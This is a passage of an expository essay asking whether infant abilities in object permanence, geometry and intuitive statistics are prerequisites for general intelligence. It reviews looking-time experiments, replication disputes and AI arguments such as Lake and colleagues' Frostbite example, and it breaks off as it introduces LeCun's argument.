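# Whether infant physical-reasoning abilities are prerequisites for general intelligence, and what the answer means for tracking progress toward AGI

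## What the question means and how infants' knowledge is tested

AI systems now help prove famous theorems, yet the best of them still fail visual questions that almost every adult answers at a glance. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). On a test of everyday visual judgement released a month earlier, people scored 93% and the best of 25 AI models scored 54%, as Guo, Gu and colleagues found in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026). Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test also lists a model from outside that group at 55%. One item shows a long library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but three leading models answered no on all three attempts, according to *Introducing Humanity's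 Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a post by Elorian, one of the two companies behind the test.

Such systems may lack something people have from infancy. Some researchers think no system can be generally intelligent without it. Others think a system could reach general intelligence without it, or acquire it late.

The dispute concerns three abilities that people show in some form in the first year or two of life. The first is basic physical reasoning. A baby who watches a parent put a tin in a cupboard and shut the door expects the tin to stay inside and not slide out through the wood. Psychologists call such everyday expectations, which people hold without formal teaching, intuitive physics. The second is geometry, the use of shapes and the layout of one's surroundings. For example, someone who wakes in a dark bedroom can find the door by following the long wall to its corner. The third is a statistical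 intuition about samples. If a jar holds mostly red sweets, people expect a handful from it to be mostly red and find it odd to draw five yellow ones in a row.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that has this ability, usually with a human adult as the standard. Psychologists who study mental tests also use the term in a narrower, statistical sense. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and these psychologists call the factor common to the scores *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out how odd it is that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work.

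Definitions of AGI differ over whether physical tasks count. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the abilities of a well-educated person and deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that "cognitive" seems to exclude tasks like walking. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an intermediate position, that the ability to act physically makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for generality.

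### Meanings of "prerequisite"

Someone who calls an infant ability a prerequisite for general intelligence could be making any of four claims, which are easy to confuse. The example of learning to read helps distinguish them.

A constitutive prerequisite for an ability is part of what the word for that ability means. Understanding is a constitutive prerequisite for reading, because a person who can pronounce every word on a page of Latin but understands none of it cannot read Latin. But understanding may well come last, after a pupil has learned the letters and the sounds, in which case nothing else the pupil learned had to be built on it.

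A causal prerequisite is an ability that a learner must acquire before others can develop. Spoken language is roughly such a prerequisite for a hearing child learning to read English, because the child sounds out the letters and recognises a word already familiar by ear. But the definition of reading does not include speech, and some people born deaf read fluently without ever having heard a word. So an ability can be a causal prerequisite in typical human development without being one for all learners.

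The ability to form lasting memories is a better candidate for a causal prerequisite for learning to read in any learner. Nobody, hearing or deaf, can learn to read if they forget by evening which marks went with which words. But this ability is not a constitutive part of reading, since some people with severe amnesia can no longer retain a new word but can still read a newspaper.

Two abilities can also be correlated without either contributing to the other. Older children in a primary school tend to throw a ball farther and read better than younger ones, but throwing practice would not improve a child's reading.

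The claims are not fully independent, since whatever holds for every possible learner also holds for children. The reverse inference is invalid, but people arguing loosely about AI often make it when they say that machines must learn about objects first because babies do.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. If knowledge of objects is constitutive of general intelligence, then a system that proves theorems but loses track of hidden objects does not qualify, and no experiment could show that it does, because the dispute is about what people want the term to cover. Researchers have to test a causal claim about human development on children, for instance by checking whether later abilities suffered in those who developed the early ability late. A causal claim about any learner is much easier to refute, because a single system that became generally intelligent without the early ability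 would disprove it. A correlation between babies' test results and their later school marks is compatible with all of these claims, but also with all of the stronger ones being false.

### Necessity

A physical-reasoning ability is necessary for high general intelligence if every system with high general intelligence has it. The ability is sufficient if every system that has it also has high general intelligence.

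Infants show that physical-reasoning abilities are not sufficient for general intelligence. A five-month-old may know that a hidden box is still there but cannot add two and three on paper. An AI system could therefore pass every infant test and still be far from AGI. A system of modest general ability that fails those tests is not evidence that the abilities are necessary, because the claim of necessity only concerns systems with high general intelligence. Only a system with high general intelligence that lacks the abilities would disprove that claim.

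The reader with amnesia shows that a causal prerequisite need not be necessary in this sense, though a constitutive one always is. A learner might need an ability to develop a general skill, then lose the ability but keep the skill. The claim that every generally intelligent system must once have had an ability is therefore different from the claim that every such system has it now, and a test of a finished system bears directly only on the second claim.

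"High" and "lacks" also need thresholds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. On a stricter measure, which requires success across repeated attempts and closely related variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%. Whether we say such a model has a given ability depends a lot on which measure we use.

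### Bodies, senses and physical knowledge

People who say that AGI needs contact with the physical world may mean that it needs a body that can act, senses that take in light, sound and touch, or knowledge of how objects behave. A person or machine can have some of these without the others. Someone paralysed from the neck down knows that a dropped glass will fall, and so does someone blind from birth. A security camera on a motorised mount has a sensor and a moving part but no knowledge of how objects behave.

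The infant abilities are a matter of knowledge, so the disagreement over definitions is less relevant than it first looks. *A Definition of AGI* excludes motor skill and touch because it aims to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and moving parts. That exclusion covers clumsy hands but not ignorance of what happens to a cup when it goes behind a box. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) draws the same distinction, noting that a system could score 95% on a battery of cognitive tests and still lack motor control or the ability to find its way around a real building. It is therefore consistent to hold that AGI requires the infant abilities but not a robot body.

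Senses and knowledge are harder to separate in practice. A model's wrong answer to the library question may result from failing to detect the gaps rather than from lacking the knowledge that books fit into them. Guo and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on their test by cause, and attributed 53% to misreading what was visible and 41% to bad inferences about things that were not visible.

Developmental psychologists ran into a similar tangle long before, except that in their case the body was what got in the way.

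### The drawbridge experiment

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched infants search for things and concluded that, until about nine months, they do not believe a hidden object still exists. If an adult covers an attractive toy with a cloth, a younger baby makes no attempt to get it back, although the baby can lift a cloth and grasp a toy. But recovering the toy requires doing both in sequence, and infants only begin to chain actions in this way at around nine months. Piaget's test may therefore have measured whether infants could coordinate their hand movements, rather than whether they knew the toy was still there.

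In the 1980s psychologists began measuring how long infants look at things instead, as Baillargeon recounts in *Infants' understanding of the physical world*. Looking requires hardly any coordination, and even very young babies look longer at novel things than at familiar ones. Researchers use this tendency in the violation-of-expectation method, which compares an infant's reactions to a possible event and a matched impossible one. Given suitable controls, they interpret longer looking at the impossible event as a sign that the infant expected something else.

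Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, applied the idea to a wooden screen hinged to the floor that swung like a drawbridge. The 21 infants, who averaged five months and twelve days old, sat one at a time on the lap of a parent, who wore glasses that blocked their view. Each session went as follows.

1. *Familiarisation.* With nothing behind it, the screen rose from flat, went over through 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, and came back. The experimenters repeated this until the infant was bored, which they defined as a fall in looking time of at least half. It took about seven trials.
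2. *The box.* The experimenters placed a bright yellow box behind the screen, in full view while the screen lay flat.
3. *The possible event.* The screen rose, hid the box, stopped at 120 degrees when it touched the box, and returned.
4. *The impossible event.* The screen rose, hid the box, and kept going through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone. When it swung back, the box stood where it had been.

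Each infant saw the two events in alternation, up to three times each. The experimenters used a one-way mirror to produce the impossible event. When the screen reached the box, they switched the lights so that the infant saw the reflection of a second, identical screen with no box behind it. They also used the mirror during familiarisation so that infants would already be used to the slight flicker. Two observers, who could not see the events and did not know their order, timed the infant's gaze through peepholes. They agreed with each other 93% of the time.

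Infants see the full swing many times during familiarisation, so only the shorter swing is new when the box appears. An infant for whom the hidden box no longer exists should therefore look longer at the shorter swing, which is the possible event. Only an infant who thinks that the box is still there, and that one solid thing cannot pass through another, should look longer at the full swing, which is the impossible event. The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials and whichever event came first, and chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.0004).

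To test whether babies simply like big swings, the experimenters showed 22 other infants the same two screen movements with the box out of the screen's path, so that neither movement was impossible. If so, these infants should also have preferred the full swing. Overall they showed no preference (p = 0.42). Infants who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials, but the effect had gone by the second pair.

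Baillargeon noticed a weakness in that control. Infants could have looked equally at the two swings because they found them equally interesting, or because they stared at the box and ignored the screen. The order effect already counted against the staring explanation. Even so, Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, ran the control without a box. Of 24 infants aged about four and a half months, half saw the box and looked longer at the impossible event. The other half saw only the screen and looked equally at both swings. Without this control, the first group's longer looking could have been a response to the screen's movement alone, so it would not have been firm evidence about hidden objects. Even with the control, the interpretation is contested. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*,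 explain looking times in this set-up by preferences for novel and familiar sights.

Researchers adapt this method to machines by showing an AI system matched videos of possible and impossible events and checking whether it scores the possible ones as more plausible. The plausibility score takes the place of looking time. In *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI*, Weihs, Yuile and colleagues (2022) built such a test around objects that vanish, pass through one another or float. Adults score close to 100% on it. Systems may not train on the test videos, because the test is meant to measure what they already expect.

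## What infants know about objects, space and chance

The drawbridge experiment tested one expectation about a box. Psychologists have since used looking times to find out what else infants expect of the physical world, and the results are patchy. At four months, babies seem to know that a ball cannot fall through a shelf, but they take no notice when a ball stops in mid-air. At nine months, they are surprised when a tall object disappears into a short pot, but not when the experimenter turns the pot upside down and lowers it over the object until nothing shows. Anyone who thinks that later intelligence depends on these abilities needs to explain the gaps as well as the successes.

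### Falling and rolling balls

*Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which four-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen and then saw it lying on the floor of a small stage. After several repetitions, the experimenters put a shelf across the ball's path, put the screen back and dropped the ball again. This time the ball turned up either on the shelf or on the floor, which it could only have reached by passing through the shelf. The infants looked longer at the ball on the floor, although that was the more familiar sight. Infants of two and a half months gave the same result with a ball that rolled towards a barrier. Control groups saw the same final scenes after possible events, and their results made it unlikely that infants simply preferred looking at one of the scenes.

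The results for gravity were different. In a companion experiment with four-month-olds, the ball repeatedly landed on a surface. The experimenters then took the surface away, and when they removed the screen, the ball was hanging in the air at its old height. The infants looked at this no longer than at a ball resting on a lower surface. *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* (Kim and Spelke, 1992) used videos of balls on a slope and found that infants begin to react to unnatural acceleration between five and seven months of age.

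Renée Baillargeon's laboratory found earlier signs that infants expect objects to fall. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy* (Baillargeon, 2002) reports that by three months, infants expect a box to fall if a hand releases it in midair. The box was in plain sight, whereas Spelke's ball was behind a screen when it stopped, which may be why the younger infants did better. Whatever the reason, there is no single age at which babies learn that things fall.

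Spelke's group explains infants' success with shelves and barriers by a principle of continuity: a moving object follows exactly one connected path, without gaps, and two objects never occupy the same place at the same time. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) tested whether four-month-olds apply the rule against gaps, using two narrow screens with a space between them. Infants saw an object pass behind both screens, either crossing the space in view or never appearing in it. Their later looking at displays of one object and of two suggested that they used whether the path was connected to work out how many objects there had been. But when an object came out from behind a wide screen too soon for its speed, their looking did not show that they inferred a second object.

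Infants seem to expect objects to move on connected, unobstructed paths before they expect them to move smoothly, as inertia requires. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) used looking times to show that infants of six and ten months expected a hidden ball's path to be connected and unobstructed. At four and six months, infants did not seem to expect the path to be smooth, and even at eight and ten months that expectation was the weaker of the two. Infants' actions suggest the opposite order. By two months, their eyes follow a moving object by extrapolating its path smoothly, and when they start to reach, at about four months, they aim for where it is going, but their searches behind screens ignore continuity altogether. The looking times therefore count against the idea that infants first learn whatever their own movements teach them.

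Adults have a similar profile. Some think that an object dropped from a moving carrier falls straight down, which is a mistake about inertia. But in all the published drawings Spelke and colleagues could find, nobody had drawn an object jumping a gap or passing through another object. They concluded that the earliest principles remain central to common sense for life, and that later beliefs add to them without replacing them. This is the core knowledge hypothesis as it applies to objects. *Core Knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) extends it to a small number of separate systems, which also cover agents, number and places.

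Infants apply this principle to solids but not to liquids. Hespos and vanMarle (2012), in *Physics for infants*, describe experiments in which five-month-olds watched a glass tip back and forth. For half of them the glass held a liquid, and for the other half it held a solid that looked the same until it moved. All the infants then saw a pipe lowered into a glass, where it sometimes sank to the bottom and sometimes stopped at the surface. Those who had watched the liquid looked longer when the pipe stopped, and those who had watched the solid looked longer when it sank.

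### Why some violations take a year to notice

Baillargeon's group has dated dozens of such expectations. The table gives some of the ages that Baillargeon reports for four kinds of event.

| Event | Age in months | What infants now take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Object passes behind a screen | 2.5 | Whether the object is behind the screen at all |
| | 3 | Whether the screen's lower edge has a gap |
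| | 3.5 | Whether the object is taller than the screen |
| Hand releases a box near a platform | 3 | Whether the box touches the platform |
| | 4.5 to 5.5 | Whether it rests on top or only touches the side |
| | 6.5 | How much of its base has support |
| | 12.5 | Whether more of a lopsided box is on the platform than off it |
| Object goes down into a container | 7.5 | Whether the object is taller than the container |
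| Cover comes down over an object | 12 | Whether the object is taller than the cover |

Infants take an object's height into account at three and a half months when it goes behind something, but only four months later when it goes into a container, and more than eight months later when it goes under a cover. Hespos and Baillargeon found that the delay for containers comes from the difference between "inside" and "behind", not from containers being harder to see or remember. They showed infants of four and a half months a hand lowering a tall object into a container half its height until only the knob on top showed, and the infants did not react. The experimenters then cut away the bottom and back of the container, which left a curved screen. Infants of the same age who saw the object lowered behind this screen looked longer at the impossible outcome. So did infants who saw the same object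 lowered in the same way behind a whole container.

Baillargeon infers that infants sort events into categories and learn about each one separately. Within a category, they start with a crude distinction and then add variables, the features that determine how an event turns out. A variable learned in one category does not carry over to others.

This seems to conflict with Spelke's claim that continuity and solidity guide reasoning from the start. A tall object that vanishes into a short pot violates those principles as badly as a ball that goes through a shelf. Baillargeon (2001) proposed a way to reconcile such failures with the claim, and Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) developed this into an account of what infants represent while they watch. A young infant's representation of an event is sparse, and might include "object inside open container" but not the height of either. The infant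 applies the principles only to what the representation includes, so if heights are missing, the infant has no grounds for surprise. Once the infant starts to represent height in events with containers, the same principles let the infant notice the violation. On this view, a child reasons with much the same principles at twelve months as at two and a half months, but applies them to far more information.

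Baillargeon proposes that infants add a variable when they see outcomes differ in cases where, by their current rule, the outcomes should be the same. For example, an infant who thinks that anything fits into any open container will at some point see a toy that does not go in, and will start to look for the reason. If every toy went in, the infant would have nothing to explain and would never learn about width.

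One result fits this account unusually well. Luo and Baillargeon placed an object behind a sheet of clear plastic edged with red tape. At six and a half months, infants looked longer when the object was not visible through the plastic. At seven months they looked longer when it was visible, and at seven and a half months the first pattern returned. Baillargeon's explanation is that the youngest infants cannot see the plastic, so they take the tape for an empty frame. By seven months, she proposes, their eyesight has improved enough to detect a surface, and they apply the rule that surfaces hide things. Within a couple of weeks they learn that clear surfaces do not. It is hard to think of a simpler explanation for such a quick decline and recovery, though this one came after the result.

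The age at which infants show an ability also depends on the test. In a task that Xu and Carey devised in 1996, two different objects come out in turn from behind a screen, which then drops to reveal only one. Infants typically don't notice anything wrong until the end of their first year, according to Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues (2012), in *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy*. But Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, reported that babies of seven and a half months could tell the two objects apart in a simpler task, where they only had to follow one continuing event.

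### Geometry

The best-known evidence on geometry in very young children comes from watching them search a room. Hermer and Spelke (1994), in *A geometric process for spatial reorientation in young children*, tested children of 18 to 24 months in a small rectangular room. Each child watched an adult hide a toy in one corner. The adult then disoriented the child by covering their eyes and turning them around, and let them search. The children mostly went to the correct corner or the one diagonally opposite, and chose each about equally often.

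The children's mistake of searching both the correct corner and the one opposite shows that they had registered which walls were longer and on which side they lay. Both corners have, say, a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, while the other two have the reverse. Hermer and Spelke then made one wall blue, which was enough to tell the matching corners apart. Adults used the blue wall at once, but the children went on searching both corners.

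Hermer and Spelke suggested that toddlers find their bearings with a system that takes in only the shape of a space. The "only" has not held up well, because *Children's Use of Landmarks* (Learmonth, Nadel and Newcombe, 2002) found that young children do use a coloured wall if the room is larger. The finding that toddlers use the shape of a room does not depend on whether they use shape alone.

For the geometry of figures, such as parallel lines and right angles, the main studies tested people older than infants. In *Core Knowledge of Geometry in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2006) tested Munduruku children and adults from remote villages in Brazil who had had little or no schooling. Participants saw sets of six drawings and had to point to the one that lacked a property the other five shared, such as having two parallel lines. The Munduruku chose correctly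 about two thirds of the time, compared with one sixth expected from guessing. Their children did about as well as their adults and as American children, but American adults did better. People therefore seem to grasp much of elementary geometry without lessons, and schooling seems to add to it.

Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, also asked participants to find the odd one out, among six four-sided figures. Five had the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and the sixth had one corner out of place. People made few errors with squares and rectangles, and more as the shape lost its equal sides, parallel sides and right angles. French adults, French kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia with little schooling all showed this pattern. Baboons learned the task with other pictures, but regular shapes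 gave them no advantage. Standard neural networks for recognising objects in images predicted the baboons' errors fairly well, but the researchers needed a model that explicitly represented properties such as "parallel" and "right angle" to predict the human errors.

The comparison with baboons reveals little about infants, because kindergarten children have already had several years of experience with building blocks, doors and picture books, and Munduruku children have had several years with looms, houses and paths. The human advantage with squares may be in place by the first birthday, or children may build it up later with the help of language. On this evidence, the case that infants understand geometry is weaker than the case that they understand objects, except when the geometry concerns the layout of a room.

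### Chance

Work on infants and probability began with speech. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, played babies two minutes of synthetic speech made up of four invented three-syllable words in random order, with no pauses or changes of stress. Within a word, the same syllable always followed the one before it. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so each possible next syllable had a probability of one in three. These probabilities were the only clue to where words began and ended. Afterwards the infants listened just under a second longer to sequences that straddled a word boundary than to the words themselves, so they must have kept track of which syllables went together.

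Judging whether a sample is likely is a different ability from picking up frequencies, and Xu and Garcia (2008) tested it in *Intuitive statistics by 8-month-old infants*. An experimenter with closed eyes took five table-tennis balls from a covered box, say four red and one white, and then uncovered the box. Infants looked longer if the box turned out to hold mostly white balls. They also made the reverse inference, from a box they had seen to the sample it should yield. When the experimenter took the same balls from a pocket instead, the contents of the box made no difference to how long the infants looked, so a mismatch in colour alone does not explain the result.

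By twelve months, infants seem to combine such proportions with their knowledge of how things move. In *Pure Reasoning in 12-Month-Old Infants as Probabilistic Inference*, Téglás, Vul and colleagues (2011) showed them films of four objects, three alike and one different, bouncing in a container with one opening. A screen then hid the container before one object came out. When the screen was there for only a fraction of a second, infants looked longer if the object that came out had been far from the opening. When it was there for two seconds, long enough for any of the objects to reach the opening, they looked longer if the odd one came out. A model that calculated the probability of each outcome from the objects' possible movements matched the looking times well.

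Later results are less consistent. *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events* (Yeung, Denison and Johnson, 2016) reviews experiments in which the experimenter draws just one ball. In one, twelve-month-olds had the right expectation when the container held three items of one colour and one of another, but not when it held twelve and four, although the odds are the same. Yet infants of ten to twelve months succeed with large collections in tasks where they crawl towards a hidden item.

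To make the contrast between draws as strong as possible, Yeung and colleagues included an impossible one. They showed 19 infants aged 8 to 11 months three boxes of 36 balls, in which all, half or none of the balls were red. A woman then drew, for instance, a red ball. Infants looked for practically the same total time whichever box it came from (p = 0.99), even when that box had held only yellow balls. But eye tracking showed that infants who saw the impossible draw spent more of their looking time on that ball and its box, and less on the other boxes. They had noticed the impossible draw, although the standard measure, total looking time, did not show it. Using many measures makes it more likely that some difference will appear by chance. The researchers had predicted this one, but with only 19 infants the study needs repeating.

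### Whether looking times can bear the weight

Almost all the findings above rest on infants looking a few seconds longer at one scene than at another. In a 1997 debate with Spelke, Marshall Haith asked how much of the cognition was in the infant's head and how much was in the theorist's. In *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition* (1998), he calls the usual interpretation of infants' behaviour "much too rich". An infant might look longer because something about a scene seems wrong, without knowing what, or because of a feature that has nothing to do with physics.

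The most specific version of this criticism concerns the drawbridge experiment. Bogartz and colleagues doubted the original interpretation because babies often prefer a familiar sight until they have seen enough of it, and the full swing was the familiar one. Cashon and Cohen (2000), in *Eight-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Possible and Impossible Events*, animated the drawbridge on a computer and varied which swing was familiar. How long infants looked depended on familiarity and novelty, and did not appear to depend on whether the event was possible.

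In 1997, Bogartz and other colleagues proposed an alternative theory that infants store something like videotapes of events and look longer at events that match none of them. Baillargeon's best reply is that infants sometimes find an ordinary event surprising. At two and a half months, they expect an object to stay out of sight behind a screen even if the screen has a large opening in its lower half. They look longer when the object appears in the opening, as it should, but not when it impossibly fails to appear. No infant has a tape of an object vanishing as it crosses an opening, but a simple rule that things behind a screen are hidden predicts both mistakes.

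Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) tested the objection more broadly in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. They pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, on expectations about objects and agents. In each study they measured how much longer infants looked at an expected but visually new event than at the one they had got used to, and how much longer still they looked at an unexpected event. Novelty had an effect of 0.24 standard deviations and unexpectedness had an effect of 0.29, or about 25% more looking.

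Different factors predicted infants' reactions to novelty and to unexpected events, which suggests that surprise is not just a reaction to novelty. Infants who got bored faster during the repetitions reacted more strongly to novelty but no more strongly to unexpected events, while younger infants showed the opposite pattern. There were some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the effect of unexpectedness to between 0.17 and 0.23, still clearly above zero. But the published papers in the pool date from 2005 onwards, so they do not include the experiments that started the argument.

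At least one of those experiments has failed to replicate. In *Eye tracking provides no evidence that young infants understand path obstruction*, Bremner, Slater and colleagues repeated the 1992 rolling-ball study with 19 four-month-olds, who were older than the original infants. The babies looked at the impossible outcome for 6.95 seconds on average and at the possible one for 5.48 seconds, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.32). Eye tracking also did not show them dwelling on the ball in its impossible place. The paper also cites two earlier failures to replicate findings on solidity.

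The first of these results is weaker evidence against Spelke than its title suggests. The infants looked 27% longer at the impossible outcome, almost exactly the average effect that Kunin and colleagues found, but nineteen infants are too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. The original study's sample was no larger, so it has the same weakness. A second experiment by Bremner and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They showed 28 infants two balls at once, one in a possible but new place and the other in a familiar but impossible one. The infants looked longer at the ball in the possible place, whereas in Spelke's experiments they had looked longer at impossible outcomes than at novel ones.

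A different measure, pupil size, has also given a late date. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* found this response to violations involving hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10 months. *ManyBabies 5*, a collaboration between many laboratories, is designed to establish when infants prefer familiar things and when they prefer new ones, and much of this dispute depends on the answer.

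The general claim that infants react to events because they are unexpected looks fairly secure. Specific claims, such as that infants know objects are solid at two and a half months, are much less secure, because many rest on one or two studies with a few dozen babies.

### Two-year-olds who look in the wrong cup

If infants know that balls do not pass through shelves, toddlers should be able to use that knowledge. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, turned Spelke's falling-ball experiment into a search game. Two-year-olds saw a ball drop behind a screen three times and land on the stage floor. The experimenter then added a shelf, put one cup on it and another directly beneath it, replaced the screen and dropped the ball again. The experimenter then removed the screen and let the child pick a cup.

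Only 12 of 30 children chose the cup on the shelf, fewer than the 25 of another 30 who reached for the upper cup with no information about where the ball was. The children who failed were not assuming that things always fall to the bottom. When the shelf had been there from the start and children had already seen the ball land on it, 80% chose correctly, because they looked where the ball had been before. But this habit cannot be the whole explanation, since two-year-olds in a later experiment failed even without an earlier landing place to go back to. At two and a half, 14 of 15 children chose correctly.

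A looking-time study is less demanding because the infant sees the outcome and only has to find it odd, while the toddler has to work out the outcome beforehand and then act on it. An infant's representation might be good enough for the first task but too weak for the second. Haith may also have been right that the infants never had anything as definite as a belief about solidity.

Whether these abilities are prerequisites depends largely on which ability is meant. If children can't use solidity to predict where a ball will land until they are two and a half, that skill cannot be a causal prerequisite for learning to talk, because a typical two-year-old already speaks in short sentences. The ability to notice a violation, which may appear two years earlier, could still be one.

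### Innate or learned

Spelke and the critics also disagree about where the knowledge comes from. *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* (Spelke, 1998) describes a range of possibilities, from knowledge that grows without any experience of objects to knowledge that experience shapes entirely. Three-month-old infants do not yet reach for objects or crawl around them, so they cannot have learned about objects that way. But they have had their eyes open for several hundred hours and may have learned by watching.

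Studies of partly hidden objects show how hard it is to tell whether an ability is learned. Four-month-olds who watch a rod move back and forth behind a block, with only its two ends showing, treat it as a single rod. When the block is removed, they look longer at two separate pieces than at a complete rod. Newborns look longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces. This change with age looks like learning. Two-month-olds show no preference, but they succeeded when Johnson and Aslin made the movement easier to see. Their eyesight had apparently held them back, and the same may be true of newborns.

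Chicks see well as soon as they hatch, which makes them easier to test. Regolin and Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a triangle hanging in an otherwise empty cage, so that the chicks never saw one thing in front of another. The chicks became attached to the triangle. Two days later they preferred a triangle with its middle covered to one with its middle missing. In chicks, the ability to complete a hidden shape is therefore innate. Spelke concluded in 1998 that the human evidence had not ruled out any part of the range, although the middle looked more plausible than either end. In *What Babies Know* (2022), she goes further and argues that human intelligence rests on a few core systems that are abstract, innate and ancient. But everyone agrees that Baillargeon's variables, which make up most of the table above, are learned.

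Whether the infant abilities are prerequisites for general intelligence does not depend on whether they are innate or learned, because an ability can support others whatever its origin. Children learn to speak, and most of them need speech before they can read. The sucking reflex is inborn, but no one thinks algebra depends on it. Similarly, if knowledge of objects is part of what "general intelligence" means, a system that learned it has it as much as one that started with it.

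Whether the core systems are innate or learned matters for what evidence researchers can find. If they are innate in every human, there are hardly any children without them to compare with the rest, so a causal claim about human development is very hard to test. If children learn the same things from experience, some will learn them later than others, and researchers can compare the earlier and later learners.

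## The case that general intelligence requires these abilities

People who think a machine needs infant physical-reasoning abilities to become generally intelligent give four different reasons. Some argue that people learn quickly because of what they already knew as babies. Yann LeCun compares the data that reaches a child's eyes with the text that trains a chatbot. Tom Zahavy argues from the way Einstein arrived at general relativity. Others think a system that cannot cope with the physical world is not general. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest, and they do not all support the same kind of prerequisite.

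### A head start in learning

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) describe what infants know as "start-up software". They focus on two parts of it, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology (the understanding that other people have goals and act on them). Children have both before they take up almost any task that interests AI researchers, and they argue that the earlier an ability appears, the more likely later learning is to build on it. Objects in a new task still persist and block one another, so the learner doesn't have to rediscover this.

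The paper's main example is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, a neural network that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score, trained on 924 hours of Frostbite. It then reached less than 10% of the score of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score, but they also learned slowly. After two hours, the 83% version was still below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice.

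People can also apply what they have learned to new goals. Someone who can play Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest score, or to beat a friend by only a few points, whereas DQN would need retraining for each goal. Lake and colleagues suspect that DQN does not divide the screen into objects. If it did, it could treat the bear in later levels as another moving object. Intuitive psychology also helps, because a person who sees an expert dodge the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without being killed by one.

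A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair, because the human players had years of experience and DQN started with nothing. Lake and colleagues agree, and reply that this is their point, since people never start from nothing and machines meant to learn like people should not either.

This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open which prior knowledge matters. The gamer had an infant's sense of objects, but also decades of experience with doors, traffic and probably other video games. The comparison shows that some of this knowledge makes learning faster, but not that the infant part does. It is also weak evidence about systems that get their prior knowledge elsewhere, such as large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. To isolate the contribution of the infant abilities, researchers would need to compare learners who differ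 in little else.

The answer also depends on how we measure general intelligence. If we measure final skill, DQN's successors nearly caught up, so their poor start mainly delayed them. If we measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, needing hundreds of hours per game is a failure. LeCun (2026) takes the second view in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, where he defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training. That definition almost requires some kind of useful prior knowledge, but not necessarily the knowledge infants have.

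Lake and colleagues' argument covers machines meant to learn and think as people do. They call it perfectly reasonable to build AI without imitating human cognition, and say their article has little bearing on such work. They also take no position on whether the start-up software is innate. The paper therefore supports a causal claim about human learning and a recommendation to engineers, but does not claim that every generally intelligent system must begin with that software.

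Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child*, attribute two kinds of failure in language models to a lack of the simpler abilities that children learn first. The models can solve a hard problem and then fail when someone changes a minor detail. They also fail at tasks that young children find easy, which is an instance of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. For example, a child first learns that spreading out a row of coins does not change how many there are, and arithmetic builds on that understanding. Luo and colleagues argue that a model's arithmetic is brittle if the model learned it without that understanding to support it.

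They acknowledge that the main weakness of this explanation is its assumption that complex abilities depend on simple ones in machines as they do in children. If intelligence can take several forms, a model's arithmetic might depend on something a child does not have. They argue that children and models may develop in similar ways. Piaget thought that very general processes drive cognitive development, and a growing capacity to represent things looks a bit like scaling up a neural network. This loose analogy makes their assumption plausible but gives little evidence for it.

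Luo and colleagues also conclude that nothing in the design of current models rules out core knowledge, and they propose to teach it to them with large amounts of artificial training data. If a model that already had advanced skills became reliable once it learned about objects, then reliable general intelligence would require that knowledge, but the knowledge would not have to come first, as it does in children.

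### How much a child sees

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with two colleagues for work on neural networks, and later left Meta to co-found AMI Labs. His best-known argument for training AI on the real world is a calculation that appears in the Brown lecture.

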